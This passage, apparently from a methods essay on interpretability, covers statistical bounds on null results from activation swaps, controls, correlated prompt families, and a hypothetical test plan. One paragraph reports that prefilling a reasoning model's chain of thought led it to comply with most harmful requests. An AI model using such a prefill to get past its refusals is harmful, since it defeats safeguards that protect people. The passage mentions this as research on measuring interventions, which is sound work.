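Gurnee and colleagues used eight passages in the language experiment and eleven in the line-length experiment. Even if the swap changed nothing in any of them, it could still affect more than a quarter of such passages. To get the upper bound on that share below 10%, researchers need 36 trials with no changes, or 54 if they allow one.

A non-significant result cannot replace this bound. Suppose a swap changes 5 of 8 reports and 2 of 8 continuations, and a control intervention changes none of them. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.03 for the reports and p = 0.47 for the continuations. This doesn't show that the swap affects only reports, and a direct comparison of 5 in 8 with 2 in 8 gives p = 0.31. Reblitz-Richardson warns against comparing two effects by which of them crosses a detection threshold, because a difference in statistical power can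 then be mistaken for a difference in kind.

The bound also applies only to the intervention that produced it. Reblitz-Richardson prefilled the chain of thought of GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, with text suggesting that a harmful request was acceptable. The model still refused all 7 requests, as if its decision could not be undone. A common approximation puts the upper bound on its compliance rate at 3/7, or 43%. When Reblitz-Richardson later tried prefills of increasing strength, the strong ones made the model comply with 6 of 10 requests, or 60%.

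A positive control helps with this, but it has to work at the same place as the intervention. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country a given city is in. Changing the representation of the country at the city's name changed the answer in 79% of pairs. Changing it at the last token of the prompt never did, although the country was almost perfectly readable there. Replacing the whole state at the last token didn't change the answer either, so the model doesn't appear to use anything about the country at that position in those layers. The same control would help with the language experiment. If replacing the whole state at the question tokens also left the continuation in Spanish, the failure of the J-space swap there wouldn't be evidence about the J-space in particular.

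Merin's rules for deciding whether a model uses a value have four possible verdicts. "Used" requires an effect at least 10 percentage points larger than a random intervention's, with an interval above zero. "Not used" requires an upper bound below 2%. Anything between is "unclear", and a test whose positive control fails is "unscorable". Meeting the 2% bound would take 183 independent trials even if none showed a change, but automated prompts can make this feasible. In one test with 1,000 pairs of arithmetic problems, the predicted change occurred in 0.3%, with an upper bound of 0.7%.

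More trials don't always help. In another of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, Llama already refused between 83% and 100% of the requests, so an intervention meant to increase refusals had almost no room to increase them. A calculation from saved data showed that no feasible number of extra trials would give a clear answer, so there was no need to run them.

### Families count for more than prompts

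These bounds assume independent trials, and prompts from one template aren't independent. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts in the same family, then *m* prompts from that family carry about as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 prompts and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 2. Writing more prompts from the same template hardly helps, because the value never goes above 1/ρ, which is also 2 here.

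The same 20 prompts provide much more information when they are spread over more families. Four families of five prompts are equivalent to about 7 independent prompts, ten families of two to about 13, and twenty families of one to 20.

Correlation between prompts from the same template (ρ) can greatly weaken a null result. If a swap changes none of 20 continuations from one template, the formula for independent trials gives an upper bound of 17% on the rate of change. If those 20 continuations are equivalent to only two independent trials, the bound is 84%. Researchers rarely know ρ in advance, so the safest approach is to score one result per template family and count each family as one trial.

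### A worked plan

This plan is a made-up example, and nobody has run it. It tests the claim that one named model uses the J-lens content for a passage's language to report the language or reason from it, but not to keep writing in that language.

If so, swapping the language should change the model's reports but not its continuations. The readout should also predict which language the model will name when a sentence could be in either of two languages. For the out-of-distribution test, the researchers change only the prompt's length, by adding 20,000 tokens of unrelated text before the passage.

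Two raters label the tasks from the prompts alone. The researchers choose the layers using 20 pilot families, which they don't use again. They apply the swap at ordinary strength to every token of the passage, the question and the model's output, and treat any run at double strength as exploratory. If the unmodified model gets a task wrong, they replace that family with the next one on a reserve list. For the ambiguous sentences, which have no right answer, they first check that the model can tell clear Danish from clear Norwegian. Without looking at any readouts, they then collect ambiguous sentences until the model has classified 30 as Danish and 30 as Norwegian.

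Each family has its own template and pair of languages, and gives one result. Fifteen languages make 105 pairs, which is enough for the three swap tests if the report questions use 40 of the 60 passages in the automatic test. The families aren't completely independent, because the same language will appear in several pairs. The researchers should therefore also report the results for each language.

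| Kind of prompt | Families | What they count | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 40 | The model names the new language and also gives the right first letter of its word for "hello" | 27 or more | 13 or fewer |
| Automatic | 60 | The continuation changes to the new language | 0 or 1 | 12 or more |
| Ambiguous | 30 for each answer | The readout predicts the model's answer | 21 or more for both answers | 17 or fewer for either answer |
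| Out-of-distribution | 40 | As for report | 27 or more | 13 or fewer |

For report and out-of-distribution prompts, a pass means the whole 95% interval is above 50%, and a fail means it is all below 50%. For automatic prompts, a pass means the whole interval is below 10%, and a fail means it is all above 10%. For ambiguous prompts, a pass means the readout beats chance for both answers, and a fail means the results rule out 75% accuracy for at least one of them. Any result between a pass and a fail counts as unclear.

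The plan also needs controls. Swaps of the same size along random directions must change no more than 4 of the 40 results in each of the report and out-of-distribution tests. On the automatic prompts, the researchers add the average difference between the model's states in the two languages, at the same tokens and layers as the swap. This must change at least 39 of the 60 continuations. If any of these controls fails, its test can't be scored. The test on ambiguous prompts can pass only if the readout's balanced accuracy is at least 10 points higher than that of a classifier that sees only the sentence.

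With these numbers, a swap that truly works on 80% of report families would pass about 98% of the time, while one that works on 70% would pass only about 70% of the time. The automatic test has 60 families because with 40, a single change would fail the test. If the true rate of change were 1%, the swap would pass about 88% of the time with 60 families but only 67% with 40. The full claim requires passing all four tests, so running four doesn't make a false success more likely, but it does increase the chance of missing a true claim.

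| Report | Automatic | Ambiguous | Out-of-distribution | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | The claim holds for this model, including in long prompts |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | The claim holds only for short prompts. Replacing the whole state in long ones could show whether the lens or the model's method is responsible |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | The model uses the content when the text settles the language, but the readout doesn't reliably show which reading it will choose |
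| Pass | Fail | Any | Any | The content affects writing as well as report, so there is no split of the kind claimed |
| Pass | Unclear or unscorable | Any | Any | Reports depend on the content, but the split remains untested |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | Any | The readout predicts answers, but there is no evidence that the model uses what it shows |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | Any | Either the model doesn't use this content or the lens has the wrong direction. The unchanged continuations are no evidence of a split |
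| Fail | Fail | Any | Any | The swap changes writing but not report, which is the opposite of the claim |

After an unclear result, researchers may also be tempted to add families until the count crosses a threshold. To prevent this, the plan should say that any follow-up will use a new set of the same size, and that they will judge it on its own.
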